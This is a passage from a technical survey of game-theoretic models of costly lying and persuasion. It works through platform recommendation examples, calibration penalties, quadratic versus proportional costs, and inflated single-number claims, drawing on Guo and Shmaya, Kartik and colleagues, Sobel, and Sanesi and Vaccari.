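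At λ = 1, customers therefore buy with probability 4/5 in the first arrangement and 1/2 in the second. The platform sells 40 of the 50 products it recommends in the first, and 30 of 60 in the second. For λ up to 5/4, the first arrangement, with distant claims, earns the platform λ/2, because it recommends 5/8 of the products and customers buy with probability 4λ/5. At λ = 5/4, customers buy every time. From λ = 2, the commitment rule holds by itself and the platform earns 3/4.

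Guo and Shmaya compare this to a seesaw. The two claims balance around the prior, and the longer the seesaw, the more a given shift of weight disturbs it. In an example from their 2018 version, quality is 0, 2 or 4 with equal probability, and a customer who buys gains the quality minus 3. The platform recommends products of quality 2 or 4. The recommended and unrecommended groups share no quality level, so the distance between them is 1, the maximum. The customer buys a recommended product with probability λ, and λ = 1 is enough for the platform to get its commitment payoff of 2/3.

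For λ between 5/4 and 2 in the three-state example, Guo and Shmaya describe a gradual shift from one strategy to the other, with the payoff rising along the way. Working through the example instead gives a payoff that stays at 5/8 until λ = 5/3, then rises as 3λ/8 until it reaches 3/4 at λ = 2. To earn more than 5/8, the platform has to recommend more than 50 products, which means leaving out some terrible ones. It can then pad the list with a mixture of terrible and poor products that looks more like the recommended group, and the cost per extra recommendation drops at once from 4λ/5 to about 3λ/5. The lower cost deters padding only if λ is at least 5/3.

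Guo and Shmaya give Airbnb's "superhosts", who must cancel less than 1 percent of bookings, as a real example of extreme claims. They argue that the strict standard protects the label, because a customer whose host cancels has good reason to be suspicious if he hears that another customer recently had the same experience. This is plausible, but the mechanism is slightly different. High claims are easier to refute, as the audit examples showed, whereas under total variation a ten-point gap counts the same however high the claim is.

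### The two-message theorem

Guo and Shmaya prove that the pattern holds for every promotion game. In these games the receiver either buys or doesn't, the sender wants a sale whatever the state, and the receiver would not buy on the prior alone but would in at least one state. For any λ above 0, the sender can get her best equilibrium payoff with a calibrated rule that uses only two claims. The receiver buys with some probability after the first claim and never after the second. The first claim leaves him exactly indifferent between buying and not buying, and the second rules out at least one state.

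The theorem requires a Wasserstein distance, which is the minimum cost of turning one distribution into the other by moving probability between states. Total variation is the case where moving a unit of probability between any two different states costs 1. Another natural choice sets the cost per unit equal to the difference in the receiver's payoff between the two states, so claiming that a terrible product is good costs more than claiming that a poor one is.

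The proof converts any equilibrium into one with truthful claims and the same payoff for the sender. For example, in the overstated equilibrium at λ = 1, the platform claims certainty when the true probability is 1/2, and the customer always buys. Each recommendation is worth 1 − 1/2 = 1/2 to the platform after the penalty. If the platform instead claims the true probability and the customer buys with probability 1/2, each recommendation is still worth 1/2.

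It remains to check that the platform has no new temptation. Suppose it pads the list until only 40 percent of the recommended products are good. Under the honest claim, each recommendation would then bring 1/2 − 0.1 = 0.4. The same padding under the old claim would have brought 1 − 0.6 = 0.4. In general, if m is the old claim, q the truth behind it and q′ the truth after padding, the triangle inequality gives

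d(q′, m) ≤ d(q′, q) + d(q, m)

The distance from q′ to m is at most the distance from q′ to q plus the distance from q to m. Padding the honest claim therefore never gains the sender more than padding the old claim did, and the old claim was already an equilibrium. This step fails for squared distance, since 0.6² = 0.36 is more than 0.1² + 0.5² = 0.26, and the theorem fails for smooth costs of this kind.

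Two complications remain. If the true chance behind a claim makes the customer strictly want to buy, he will not agree to buy only some of the time. The proof deals with this by mixing in products from the unrecommended group until he is indifferent. And if several claims lead to a sale, the proof merges them into one average claim. This is where it needs a Wasserstein distance in particular. With such a distance, the sender could have spread any misuse of the merged claim over the original claims at the same total cost, so merging creates no new opportunity. Ordinary straight-line distance satisfies the triangle inequality but is not a Wasserstein distance, so the theorem doesn't cover it when there are three or more states. (With two states it is a multiple of |m − q|, and the theorem applies.)

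### Why the sender gains from a higher cost of her own lies

In a calibrated equilibrium the sender incurs no penalty, so her payoff there doesn't change when λ rises. Any deviation that involves a false claim then incurs a larger penalty. Every calibrated equilibrium therefore survives an increase in λ, and new ones may appear. Since the sender's best payoff always comes from a calibrated equilibrium, it never falls as λ rises.

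The argument needs both halves because an equilibrium with overstated claims may not survive a higher penalty. In the one at λ = 1, each bad product on the list brings the platform 1 and costs it 1. At λ = 1.1 it would cost 1.1, so the platform would drop the bad products. If the sender's best equilibrium were of this kind, a higher penalty could leave her worse off.

In *Covert learning and disclosure*, Escudé (2026) reaches a similar result with hard limits in place of a penalty. His sender investigates in private, and what she finds determines which messages she may send. The prior is again 1/4. She earns nothing if the receiver's final belief is below 0.4, 1 if it is between 0.4 and 0.8, and 3 if it is 0.8 or more. With commitment, she would bring the belief to 0.8 as often as possible and earn about 0.94. Without commitment, if her only certificate requires a belief of at least 0.5,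 the receiver suspects that she gathered just enough evidence to obtain it. His belief then rises only to 0.5, and she earns 0.5. If she can also get a certificate that requires 0.9, she uses that one and earns about 0.83. Like the platform with a low λ, she makes a more extreme claim than she would with commitment.

Escudé also finds an exception, where extra means of proof can hurt a sender who otherwise has no way of proving news better than the prior. Once the receiver knows that she could have proved good news, he becomes skeptical of her claims of ignorance.

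The effect on the receiver is less settled. Feng and Tang, whose receiver trusts the claims he hears, construct an example in which he does better when the sender has some room for error than when she must be perfectly calibrated. Their best reporting rule also differs from Guo and Shmaya's, although it uses the same absolute distance. It overstates high probabilities, understates low ones and is exact in between. Because the receiver takes claims at face value, the sender benefits directly from overstatement, so she overstates as much as her error allowance permits.

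### Which equilibrium?

All the payoffs above are from the sender's best equilibrium, but there are other equilibria. For any λ, there is a babbling equilibrium, as in cheap talk, in which the platform claims a 1/4 chance for every product and the customer never buys, whatever the platform claims. Full disclosure is also an equilibrium when λ is at least 1.

Guo and Shmaya find the uninformative equilibrium hard to believe when λ is high. Suppose a customer who expects to hear "1/4" is told that a product is certainly good. If that were far from the truth, the platform would incur a large penalty for saying it, so he ought to conclude that it is probably close to the truth. The equilibrium concept doesn't require this inference, because it places no limits on how he reacts to messages he never expected to receive.

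They therefore use extensive-form rationalizability, which doesn't assume that players guess each other's strategies correctly. It assumes instead that each player, at every point, explains what he has seen as rational behaviour by the other as far as he can. If λ is high enough, every miscalibrated rule is strictly worse for the sender than some other rule, whatever the receiver does. The receiver infers this and takes every claim at face value, including surprising ones. The sender anticipates this and chooses a calibrated rule that gives her the commitment payoff.

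The first step needs a distance with a kink at the truth, meaning that the cost of a small misstatement is at least proportional to its size. A sender who misreports can keep the same messages and make them accurate by changing how often she sends each one. This reduces her gain from persuasion by an amount at most proportional to her miscalibration. It also saves her a misreporting cost at least proportional to her miscalibration, so the correction is worthwhile when λ is large enough. With a smooth cost, the saving on a small misstatement is too small to guarantee this.

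The λ that this requires can be well above the level at which commitment becomes possible. In the platform example it is 4, compared with 2 for the binding rule. If a customer buys only when he hears a claim just above 1/4, the platform can make that claim accurately about nearly every product, and each further bad product would add only about 1/4 to the total overstatement. The platform would therefore add bad products unless λ/4 were at least 1.

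Above that level, neither the silent equilibrium nor full disclosure survives. A platform that knows its customers take claims at face value will not accept 25 sales when an accurate claim of 1/2, or one slightly above it, brings 50. The reasoning that restores communication therefore also rules out the honest equilibrium, which customers would prefer, and leaves them with a gain of about 0.

The conclusion also depends on the customer knowing that λ is high. If he thought the platform might face only a small penalty for false claims, he would find a surprising claim of certainty much less convincing. Pei's sellers, whose costs are private, are in that position. Jain and Perchet do not have to choose among equilibria, because their decision-maker does no strategic reasoning and trusts any forecaster who passes the calibration test.

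For some games, the argument fails whatever the value of λ. Suppose a good product is worth 0 to the customer and a bad one −1. Even a claim that the product is certainly good leaves him indifferent, so never buying is always a reasonable response, and every calibrated rule survives. Guo and Shmaya show that almost any small change in the receiver's payoffs removes such cases.

Outside that kind of case, the commitment result applies well beyond promotion games. Guo and Shmaya prove that in almost any game with finitely many states and actions, some equilibrium gives the sender a payoff arbitrarily close to her commitment payoff when λ is high enough. The 2018 version shows that if the distance has a kink, she gets her full commitment payoff in every finite game, with a calibrated rule. The results also extend to a sender who has only partial information about the state, such as a forecaster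 of house sales, provided that she can claim no more precision than her information allows.

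## Theory: claimed distributions when the cost is quadratic

The two-message theorem covers penalties proportional to the distance, but the penalty that comes out of a Brier score or a two-sided audit grows, at least near the truth, with the square of the distance. A squared penalty undermines the accurate claim of 1/2 that goes with the platform's binding rule. If the customer buys every time, adding k bad products to the list brings k more sales and a total penalty of λk²/(4(50 + k)). For small enough k this is less than k however high λ is, so some padding always pays. At λ = 10 the platform would add about 14.5 bad products, and at λ = 100 about one. (The model lets the platform recommend a product with a small probability, so fractions of a product make sense.)

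The customer can work out that the platform would pad the list, and even one extra bad product would take his belief below 1/2, so he doesn't buy.

A stronger accurate claim has the same problem. If the platform claims that 60 percent of the products it recommends are good, and 60 percent are, padding the recommendations with a few bad products still adds almost no penalty. Under a squared penalty, then, no accurate claim that leads to a sale is credible at any λ. This includes a claim of certainty, so full disclosure is never an equilibrium, whereas under a proportional penalty it is one from λ = 1. Senders inflate numbers for the same reason in *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs*, where the penalty is lowest at the truth and each further step away from it adds more.

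### How far the platform overstates

Neither version of Guo and Shmaya's paper solves the squared case, so this calculation is new, though it uses their definitions. Suppose the customer buys with probability ρ after the claim m and never after any other claim. The platform makes the claim m about R products in 100. These include all 25 good ones, because each good product brings a sale and narrows the gap between the claim and the truth. The true chance that a product with this claim is good is then q = 25/R, and the total penalty is λR(m − q)².

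One more bad product raises the penalty in two ways. The platform pays λ(m − q)² on the new product itself. The new product also lowers q by about q/R, which widens the gap on every product already on the list and adds about 2λq(m − q) over the whole list. Together these come to

λ(m − q)² + 2λq(m − q) = λ(m − q)(m + q) = λ(m² − q²)

The platform keeps adding bad products as long as ρ exceeds this amount. As q falls the amount rises, so there is one stopping point, where

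λ(m² − q²) = ρ

If m equals q, the left side is zero, so ρ must be zero too. This is the general reason accurate claims don't sell anything.

The platform would like q to be as low as the customer will tolerate, which is 1/2, and would like him to buy every time. With q = 1/2 and ρ = 1 the condition gives

m = √(1/4 + 1/λ)

Half of all products sell, and each sale is worth 1 − λ(m − 1/2)² after the penalty. Since the condition also says that 1 = λ(m − 1/2)(m + 1/2), this simplifies to λ(m − 1/2), and the platform's payoff per product is

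λ(m − 1/2)/2

At λ = 4, for example, the claim is 0.707. The platform sells 50 of every 100 products and incurs penalties worth 8.58 sales, which leaves 41.42. Adding one bad product would bring one more sale but raise the penalty by 1.02, while dropping one would lose a sale and reduce the penalty by only 0.98.

The formula for the claim reaches its maximum of 1 at λ = 4/3. For smaller λ, the platform claims certainty and the customer buys only with probability λ(1 − 1/4) = 3λ/4. Each recommendation is then worth 3λ/4 − λ/4 = λ/2, and the payoff is λ/4.

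| λ | Claimed chance (true chance 1/2) | Purchase probability | Penalty, per product | Platform's payoff | Best payoff if the penalty is proportional |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.125 | 0.250 | 0.250 |
| 4/3 | 1 | 1 | 0.167 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| 4 | 0.707 | 1 | 0.086 | 0.414 | 0.500 |
| 10 | 0.592 | 1 | 0.042 | 0.458 | 0.500 |
| 100 | 0.510 | 1 | 0.005 | 0.495 | 0.500 |

The last two columns are comparable because in both, λ is the penalty for claiming that a product is certainly good when it is certainly bad. The platform's payoff is the same in both columns up to λ = 4/3, but it reaches that payoff differently. At λ = 1, for example, it makes an accurate claim under the proportional penalty and sells 25 products in 100. Under the squared penalty, it sells 37.5 but loses the value of 12.5 sales to the penalty.

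No equilibrium gives the platform more than the payoffs in the fifth column. In any equilibrium with sales, its payoff is ρ/(2(m + q)), or equivalently λ(m − q)/2. When λ is at least 4/3, the first expression is largest at ρ = 1 and q = 1/2. When λ is lower, the second is largest at m = 1 and q = 1/2. Using several purchase claims doesn't help, because in equilibrium each must yield the same net amount per good product.

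Customers may well prefer other equilibria. At λ = 4, any claim from 0.707 up to 1 can be the one customers act on. If they act only on the claim "certainly good", a recommended product has a true chance of √(1 − 1/4), or 0.866, of being good, and the platform recommends about 29 products. The platform earns 0.268 instead of 0.414, and the customer gains 0.211 instead of 0, close to the 0.25 he would get from full disclosure.

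### Paying for an exaggeration that fools nobody

At λ = 4, a customer who hears a claim of 70.7 percent knows that the true chance is 50 percent. More generally, if he always buys after a claim m, the true chance is √(m² − 1/λ), so he can always correct for the inflation. The inflated claim gives him the same information as an accurate claim of 50 percent would, but the platform pays about a sixth of its revenue in penalties for making it.

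The platform can't avoid the penalty by making a smaller claim. If customers bought after a claim of 60 percent at λ = 4, the platform would add bad products to the list until only a third of those recommended were good. Customers are therefore right to ignore a claim of 60 percent, and the platform has to keep claiming 70.7 percent. The inflated claim resembles education in the early signalling models, where a message is believable because it is costly to send.

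If customers were as trusting as Feng and Tang's receiver, the platform at λ = 10 would claim 1/2, let the true chance fall to 0.387 and sell 64.5 products in 100. Its payoff would be 0.56, compared with 0.458 when customers see through the claim, and customers would lose 14.5 per 100 products.

To see through the claim, customers must know λ, or at least have learned from experience what share of recommended products is good when they hear a given claim. A customer who believes that λ is 4 buys after hearing 70.7 percent. If λ is really 3, only 41 percent of the recommended products are good and he loses money on average. Escudé's receiver has an easier task because he can assume that the sender only just met the minimum her certificate requires. A quadratic penalty sets no minimum, so the customer has to infer how much the claim is exaggerated.

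As λ rises above 4/3, the platform exaggerates so much less that its total penalty falls. For large λ, the inflation is about 1/λ and the total penalty about 1/(2λ) per product. *Truth and Deception* (2026) has a similar result for a sender who reports a number: if she faces no separate cost of deceiving, a higher lying cost always reduces the penalties she incurs. In the platform example, this fails below λ = 4/3, where the claim stays at 1 and the penalty grows as λ/8.

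The platform's gain from a higher λ also depends on customers accepting a lower claim. Suppose λ rises from 4 to 5 but customers still act only on a claim of 70.7 percent. The platform then cuts its list to about 46 products, of which 55 percent are good, and its payoff falls from 0.414 to 0.399. If customers instead learn to accept the new minimum claim of 67.1 percent, its payoff rises to 0.427. Under a proportional penalty, the old accurate claim would still work.

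### Why the proof for proportional costs fails

The method behind the two-message theorem would replace the claim of 0.707 in the overstated equilibrium at λ = 4 with an accurate claim of 1/2. It would also lower the purchase probability from 1 to 0.828, the platform's original payoff from each recommendation after the penalty. The platform would still earn 0.414 if it followed the rule.

The platform wouldn't stick to the rule. Suppose it pads the list until only 40 percent of the recommended products are good, which means recommending 62.5 of every 100 products. Under the old claim, the gap grows from 0.207 to 0.307, the penalty on each recommendation rises from 0.172 to 0.377, and the platform's payoff drops to 0.389. Under the honest claim, the gap grows from 0 to 0.1, the penalty is only 0.04, and the payoff rises to 0.493.

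The triangle inequality would have prevented this. Squares violate it by the last term in

(a + b)² = a² + b² + 2ab

With a = 0.207 for the original overstatement and b = 0.1 for the new padding, the last term is 0.041, or 0.166 after multiplying by λ. The platform incurs this part of the penalty only if it was already overstating. Inflation is therefore useful because it moves the platform to a steeper part of the curve, where further padding raises the penalty more, while an honest claim moves it back to the flat part.

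Other strictly proper scores have the same defect. Write D(q, m) for the Bregman divergence, the expected cost of claiming m when the truth is q. Repeating the calculation above shows that one more bad product raises the total penalty by

λ[D(0, m) − D(0, q)]

D(0, m) is the cost of claiming m about a product that is certainly bad. The difference is zero when m = q, so an accurate claim of less than certainty is not credible under any of these scores. Lovén and Tarkoma's receiver announces in advance which reports he will approve, and he also sets the threshold above the probability he needs.

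Euclidean (straight-line) distance is easy to confuse with its square. With two states, the Euclidean distance between the claimed and true distributions is √2 × |m − q|, which has a kink at the truth. Its square, 2(m − q)², has no kink. So for a high enough λ, under the result for kinked distances in Guo and Shmaya's 2018 version, a sender whose cost is based on Euclidean distance gets her full commitment payoff, while one whose cost is based on its square may only get close to it.

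Taking a square root can also restore the kink. Feng and Tang's squared calibration error is the square root of the average squared gap over all claims. If the platform adds k bad products to its 50 and claims 1/2 for all of them, this measure equals k/(20√(50 + k)), which is roughly proportional to k when k is small. With a penalty of λ per unit of this measure, the platform would keep to the binding rule once λ reaches 2. An auditor can therefore square the errors to give large ones more weight and still deter small ones, as long as the penalty is proportional to the root.

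A fixed penalty for failing a test, as in Jain and Perchet's repeated forecasting model, avoids the quadratic penalty's flat start in a different way, because a forecaster who exceeds the margin slightly is penalized as much as one who exceeds it by a lot.

### The Kullback–Leibler example

Guo and Shmaya do solve one smooth case, which uses the same platform with the Kullback–Leibler divergence as the distance. For this measure D(0, m) is −ln(1 − m), so the platform stops padding when λ ln((1 − q)/(1 − m)) = ρ. With q = 1/2 and ρ = 1, the claim and the payoff are

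m = 1 − e^(−1/λ)/2

payoff = λ ln(2e^(1/λ) − 1)/4

The customer always buys, and the true chance behind the claim is 1/2. Guo and Shmaya describe the platform as overshooting to gain credibility.

When the truth is close to 1/2, this divergence is about 2(m − q)², so the results should match those for the squared penalty with λ twice as high. They do when λ is large. At λ = 5 the claim is 0.591 and the payoff is 0.458, compared with 0.592 and 0.458 under the squared penalty at λ = 10.

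The two cases differ sharply when λ is small. Guo and Shmaya write that the payoff goes from 0 to 1/2 as λ goes from 0 to infinity, but their formula tends to 1/4 at the lower end. At λ = 0.1 the platform claims 99.998 percent and still earns 0.267, while under a squared penalty with λ = 0.2 it would earn only 0.05. The divergence grows without limit as a false claim approaches certainty, so the platform can always find a claim strong enough to make the penalty for padding the list large. Each bad product on the list then brings a penalty about equal to the gain from its sale, leaving the platform with roughly the value of the 25 good sales. If the platform claims certainty, even one bad product on the list brings an infinite penalty, so full disclosure is an equilibrium at any λ above 0.

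Guo and Shmaya's 2018 version gives an example with three quality levels. A quarter of products are worthless (quality 0), a quarter have quality 2 and half have quality 4, and a customer who buys gains the quality minus 3. Under the commitment rule, the platform recommends every product of quality 2 or 4 and a third of the worthless ones, so 10 percent of recommended products are worthless, 30 percent have quality 2 and 60 percent have quality 4. At any λ, the platform would want to depart from this rule by recommending more worthless products. In equilibrium it instead recommends the same products as under the rule but understates the worthless share. At λ = 1 it claims 3.7 percent worthless, 32.1 percent of quality 2 and 64.2 percent of quality 4. The two better grades keep their true ratio of one to two, so the only distortion is in the share of worthless products, the ones the platform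 is tempted to add. The platform's payoff is 0.80, compared with 0.83 under commitment.

Guo and Shmaya cite their Redfin count as a real example of overshooting. If Redfin could tell which homes would sell, and customers responded to every "hot home" label, the squared formula would put λ at 1/(0.7² − 0.531²), or about 4.8 times what Redfin gains from a label. This indicates the scale of λ but isn't an estimate, since Redfin may not have inflated the claim on purpose.

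### High costs and the exceptional game

As λ rises, the payoff approaches 1/2 in both cases, in line with Guo and Shmaya's result that a high cost brings the sender close to her commitment payoff in almost every game. The proof requires the distance to be convex in the truth, which holds for the squared distance and the Kullback–Leibler divergence. It works by giving up a little of the commitment payoff to allow padding.

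In the platform example, this means aiming for a true chance of 0.52 instead of 0.50. If the claim of 0.52 were accurate, the platform would recommend 48 products in 100 and earn 0.481. The customer would strictly prefer to buy, so he would still buy if padding lowered the true chance to 0.51.

Guo and Shmaya next bound the distance between the truth and the belief that a message is meant to produce. They use a simpler game in which the sender either names an action that the receiver must take, incurring a penalty for this distance, or stays silent at no cost. This game has an equilibrium, and the sender earns at least 0.481 in it because she could always follow the accurate rule. She would stay silent rather than send a message whose penalty exceeded anything she could gain from it. If payoffs are at most B in absolute value, the distance is therefore at most 2B/λ for any message she sends.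 When λ is high enough, the truth is so close to the intended belief that the receiver would choose the named action without being required to, so the simpler game's equilibrium is also an equilibrium of the original.

The general bound is very conservative. With B = 1 and a squared distance, it guarantees that the truth is within 0.02 of the claim only when λ is at least 5,000. The exact condition, 0.52² − 1/λ ≥ 1/4, holds from about λ = 49. At λ = 100, a platform that claims a chance of 0.52 has a true chance of 0.510 and earns 0.485.

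"Almost every game" means every game in which each action the receiver might sensibly take is his only best choice at some belief. Guo and Shmaya's exception is again the game in which a good product is worth 0 to the customer and a bad one −1. With commitment, the platform would reveal everything, the customer would be indifferent about the good products and buy them, and the platform would earn the share of products that are good. Under a smooth penalty, the platform earns nothing for any λ.

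The customer buys only if he is certain that the product is good, so the platform has to claim certainty and be right every time. But the first bad product behind that claim adds λ(1² − 1²) = 0 to a squared penalty, so the platform would include a few. Even at λ = 1,000,000, about one recommended product in two million would be bad, which would be enough to stop the customer from buying. The platform can't respond with a stronger claim, as it usually would, because no claim is stronger than certainty. A penalty with a kink solves the problem, and so does the Kullback–Leibler divergence, because it isn't smooth at certainty.

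Raising the value of a good product from 0 to 0.01 also removes the exception, because the customer will then buy at a belief of about 0.99. Under the squared penalty, a claim that the product is certainly good corresponds to a true probability of √(1 − 1/λ), which is high enough for the customer to buy when λ is at least about 51.

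## Theory: claims about a single number

In many reports, the sender has to name a single value instead of giving probabilities. An estate agent quotes one price, a teacher gives one grade and a loan applicant states one income. A high penalty has a different effect in these cases than when the sender can claim a distribution.

Now suppose the platform can call each product only "good" or "bad", and pays a penalty of λ for each bad product it calls good. While λ is below 1, out of every 100 products the platform calls 25 bad ones good along with the 25 that really are. The customer buys with probability λ when he hears "good", and the platform earns λ/4 per product. It earned the same when it could claim probabilities and the penalty was proportional, but that payoff kept rising until it reached 1/2 at λ = 2, whereas this one stops at 1/4. Once λ exceeds 1, calling a bad product good costs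 more than a sale is worth, so the platform reports honestly and sells only the 25 good products. To sell 50, it would have to say "good with probability 1/2", which it can't do when the only labels are "good" and "bad".

### Inflation without an upper limit

When the state is a number, a sender can choose how much to exaggerate, and a quadratic penalty again leads her to exaggerate. In the budget example from the first section, the receiver wants to spend the right amount t and the sender wants him to spend t + b. Each loses the square of the distance between actual spending and the amount they want. Suppose b is 1/4, which is just enough to make cheap talk useless, and the sender incurs a penalty of λ(m − t)² for claiming m.

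Kartik, Ottaviani and Squintani (2007), in *Credulity, lies, and costly talk*, solve a general version of this problem, writing k for λ. The simplest case lets t be any number, however high or low. Suppose the receiver expects every claim to be too high by v, and subtracts v. If the sender adds a further ε to her claim, he spends ε more. Her loss from his spending falls from b² to (b − ε)², and her penalty rises from λv² to λ(v + ε)². The net gain is

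2bε − ε² − 2λvε − λε²

For small ε the first and third terms dominate, and they cancel if v = b/λ. The remainder is −(1 + λ)ε², so she loses by moving in either direction. In equilibrium, every sender therefore overstates by b/λ and incurs a penalty of λ(b/λ)² = b²/λ.

At λ = 4, the sender adds 1/16 to the truth and incurs a penalty of 1/64. At λ = 1/4, she adds 1 and incurs a penalty of 1/4. The lower λ makes the penalty for a given lie 16 times smaller, but her lie is 16 times larger, so her total penalty is 16 times larger. The receiver subtracts the inflation and spends exactly t in both cases. The sender would therefore be better off with a higher λ, which gives her the same spending and a smaller penalty. She can't gain by exaggerating less on her own, because the receiver would still subtract b/λ from her report and spend too little.

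If t cannot be below 0, a sender at 0 has no lower state to distinguish herself from, so in the least costly equilibrium she tells the truth. Inflation then builds up from there. Let ρ(t) be the claim made in state t. To seem one unit higher, a sender has to raise her claim by ρ′(t), and each unit of that adds 2λ(ρ(t) − t) to her penalty. Her gain from seeming one unit higher is 2b. The two are equal when

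ρ′(t) = b / (λ(ρ(t) − t))

Near t = 0, claims are almost true and the penalty for exaggerating is small, so claims have to rise steeply with t for neighbouring states to be distinguishable. With b = 1/4 and λ = 1, inflation reaches half of its full value of 1/4 at t = 0.05 and 90 percent of it at t = 0.35.

A proportional penalty, λ|m − t|, removes the inflation, as it did for claimed probabilities. If the receiver believes the report, overstating by ε gains the sender less than 2bε but adds λε to her penalty, so honesty is an equilibrium if λ is at least 2b. In Bhowmik, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), *Who Says What*, a person reporting to a trusting neighbour in a network also tells the truth if she would gain little enough by misleading him.

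### Lies that do not deceive

The inflated budget claim is false, but it doesn't mislead anyone. Sobel (2019), in *Lying and Deception in Games*, distinguishes lying from deception. A message is a lie if its accepted meaning is that the state is in some set and the sender knows that it isn't, whether or not the receiver believes it. A message is deceptive if it leaves the receiver with beliefs further from the truth than another available message would have. Sobel calls exaggeration that everyone expects and discounts "puffery", which is lying without deception. The sender who tells the plain truth in the budget example deceives without lying, because her claim is true but leaves the receiver with a belief that is b/λ too low.

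Accurate probabilities don't rule out deception in this sense either. Under the platform's binding rule, the claim that a recommended product has a 1/2 chance of being good is correct on average. But the claim is deceptive for each bad product on the list, because the customer would have known the product was bad if the platform had left it off. The claim is not deceptive by Eilat and Neeman's measure, because the platform is following the rule the customer expects.

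Inflated claims do deceive receivers who take them literally. In another example, Kartik and colleagues remove the lying cost and assume that a share α of receivers believe whatever they hear. The sender wants average spending of t + b. The other receivers see through her and spend t, so she has to claim t + b/α. With b = 1/4 and α = 1/4, she overstates by 1, the trusting receivers overspend by 1, and average spending is t + 1/4, as she wants. When α is smaller, she exaggerates more and each trusting receiver loses more.

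Kartik and colleagues apply this to banks that publish investment research while seeking business from the companies they write about. If every investor discounted the bias, it would only make the research less informative, and the bank would have its own reasons to separate its research department from the one seeking business. But if some investors are trusting, the bank profits from the conflict of interest, and a rule that forces the separation protects those investors.

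### A highest possible claim

Grades, scores and percentages have a maximum, which limits how far a sender can inflate them. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* studies this case, with both the state t and the claim between 0 and 1. Full revelation would require every sender with t above 0 to overstate, but a sender at t = 1 cannot claim anything higher. So at any λ, senders in some of the highest states must make the same claim.

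In the equilibria the paper focuses on, low states separate and high states pool. Below a cutoff, each sender makes a distinct, inflated claim that reveals her state, and above it everyone claims 1. With all values of t equally likely, the equation for ρ(t) above has the solution

e^(−λρ/b) = 1 − (λ/b)(ρ − t)

The solution reaches the maximum claim at

t = 1 − (b/λ)(1 − e^(−λ/b))

With b = 1/4 and λ = 1, this is 0.75. The pool starts lower, at about 0.66, because a sender just below 0.75 would rather be mistaken for a higher one.

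At the cutoff, the sender is indifferent between revealing her state and claiming 1. If she reveals her state, she claims 0.90 and the receiver spends 0.66, so she loses 0.0625 from the spending and 0.059 in penalties. If she claims 1, the receiver spends 0.83, the middle of the pool, which is much closer to the 0.91 she wants. She then loses only 0.006 from the spending but 0.115 in penalties. Her total loss is about 0.12 either way. Nobody makes a claim between 0.90 and 1.

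| λ (with b = 1/4) | Pool starts at | Overstatement just below the pool | Spending after a claim of 1 | Receiver's average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (cheap talk) | 0 | none | 0.50 | 0.083 |
| 0.25 | 0.28 | 0.57 | 0.64 | 0.032 |
| 1 | 0.66 | 0.24 | 0.83 | 0.003 |
| 4 | 0.90 | 0.06 | 0.95 | 0.0001 |

The last column is relevant to whether the receiver should let the sender decide. If he did, she would overspend by 1/4 every time, for a squared error of 0.0625. That is smaller than his error of 0.083 under cheap talk, but larger than his error even at λ = 0.25. Dessein (2002) showed that under cheap talk a decision-maker does better by delegating whenever the sender's bias is small enough for talk to be informative. With lying costs, the paper's numerical results show the receiver doing better by listening than by delegating for every b when λ is at least 1/4.

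As λ falls towards 0, claims become extremely inflated but can still be informative. With b = 1/8, cheap talk could tell the receiver whether t was below or above 1/4. If λ is at most 1/64, there is an equilibrium in which every sender claims 1 and the receiver still learns this, because senders can claim 1 in more than one way. A reader of recommendation letters might similarly distinguish "excellent" from "truly excellent". If b exceeds 1/4 by at least λ, every sender claims 1 and the receiver learns nothing.

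The equilibrium in which the sender names a single value survives when she can also be vague. The paper shows this for a sender who always wants to seem as high as possible and who can say nothing, or name a range, without penalty as long as the range contains the truth. The receiver treats any range as if the state were at the bottom of it, so no sender gains by being vague. This is why vagueness doesn't give the sender what a claim about probabilities does. "Good or bad" is true of every product, so the customer is free to assume the worst. Claiming "good with probability 1/2" carries a penalty if too many of the products are bad, which gives the customer a reason not to assume the worst.

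### A yes-or-no decision

The budget receiver adjusts his spending to each claim, but many receivers can only accept or refuse. The sender then has no reason to exaggerate more than she needs to for acceptance. Sanesi and Vaccari (2026) study this case in *A Case for Competition in Information Provision*, building on earlier work by Vaccari. They also write k for the cost intensity but use λ differently, as an index of the receiver's skepticism.

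Suppose the state t is equally likely to be anywhere from −1 to 1. The receiver gets t if he says yes and 0 if he says no, so with full information he would say yes whenever t is at least 0. The sender gains 1 from a yes in every state. With λ = 4, the penalty for a lie of size 1/2 is 4 × 1/4 = 1, so she never lies by more than that. Sanesi and Vaccari call the furthest claim worth making in a given state the sender's reach.

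In equilibrium there is a lowest claim, m*, that the receiver accepts. Senders with states between m* − 1/2 and m* all claim exactly m*, and everyone else tells the truth. Even a sender whose state is 0.1, whom the receiver would accept if he knew the state, has to exaggerate, because the receiver rejects claims below m*. The average state among those who claim m* is m* − 1/4. The receiver accepts only if this average is at least 0, so m* must be at least 0.25. It can't sensibly exceed 0.5, because the penalty for claiming more than 0.5 would outweigh the gain from acceptance for any sender with a negative state, so the receiver should accept such claims.

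| | States that get a yes | Receiver's loss against full information | Sender's average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold claim 0.25 | −0.25 and above | 0.016 | 0.542 |
| Threshold claim 0.5 | 0 and above | 0 | 0.417 |
| Honest reports | 0 and above | 0 | 0.500 |

In the least informative of these equilibria, where the threshold is 0.25, senders with states from −0.25 to 0 get a yes they don't deserve. At a threshold of 0.5 the receiver makes no mistakes. Only senders with states between 0 and 0.5 lie there, and although they all deserve a yes, they would be better off if no one could lie. Whether a sender benefits from stricter penalties depends on the equilibrium. For λ of at least 1, her payoff at the lower threshold is 1/2 + 1/(12√λ), which falls as λ rises, while her payoff at the higher threshold is 1/2 − 1/(6√λ), which increases with λ.

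Both payoffs approach 1/2, the payoff from full disclosure. A sender allowed to claim a distribution could say every time that the state is equally likely to be anywhere from −1 to 1. This claim would be accurate, and the average state would be 0, so the receiver would be just willing to say yes and the sender would earn 1.

Standard arguments about how a receiver should read unexpected claims do not narrow down the threshold. Sanesi and Vaccari show that the whole family of equilibria survives even a demanding test of this kind, so they add their own condition, that a claim many senders share must be no more persuasive than the claims just below it. Suppose the threshold is 0.4, so the average state behind that claim is 0.15 and the receiver strictly prefers yes. Under their condition he must also say yes to 0.39, and the senders would then drop to 0.39. Only at a threshold of 0.25, where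 he is indifferent, can a slightly lower claim get a no. Sanesi and Vaccari acknowledge that this condition is an assumption about beliefs and does not follow from Bayes' rule. The receiver would prefer a threshold of 0.5 if he could settle on it.

### A second sender who wants the opposite

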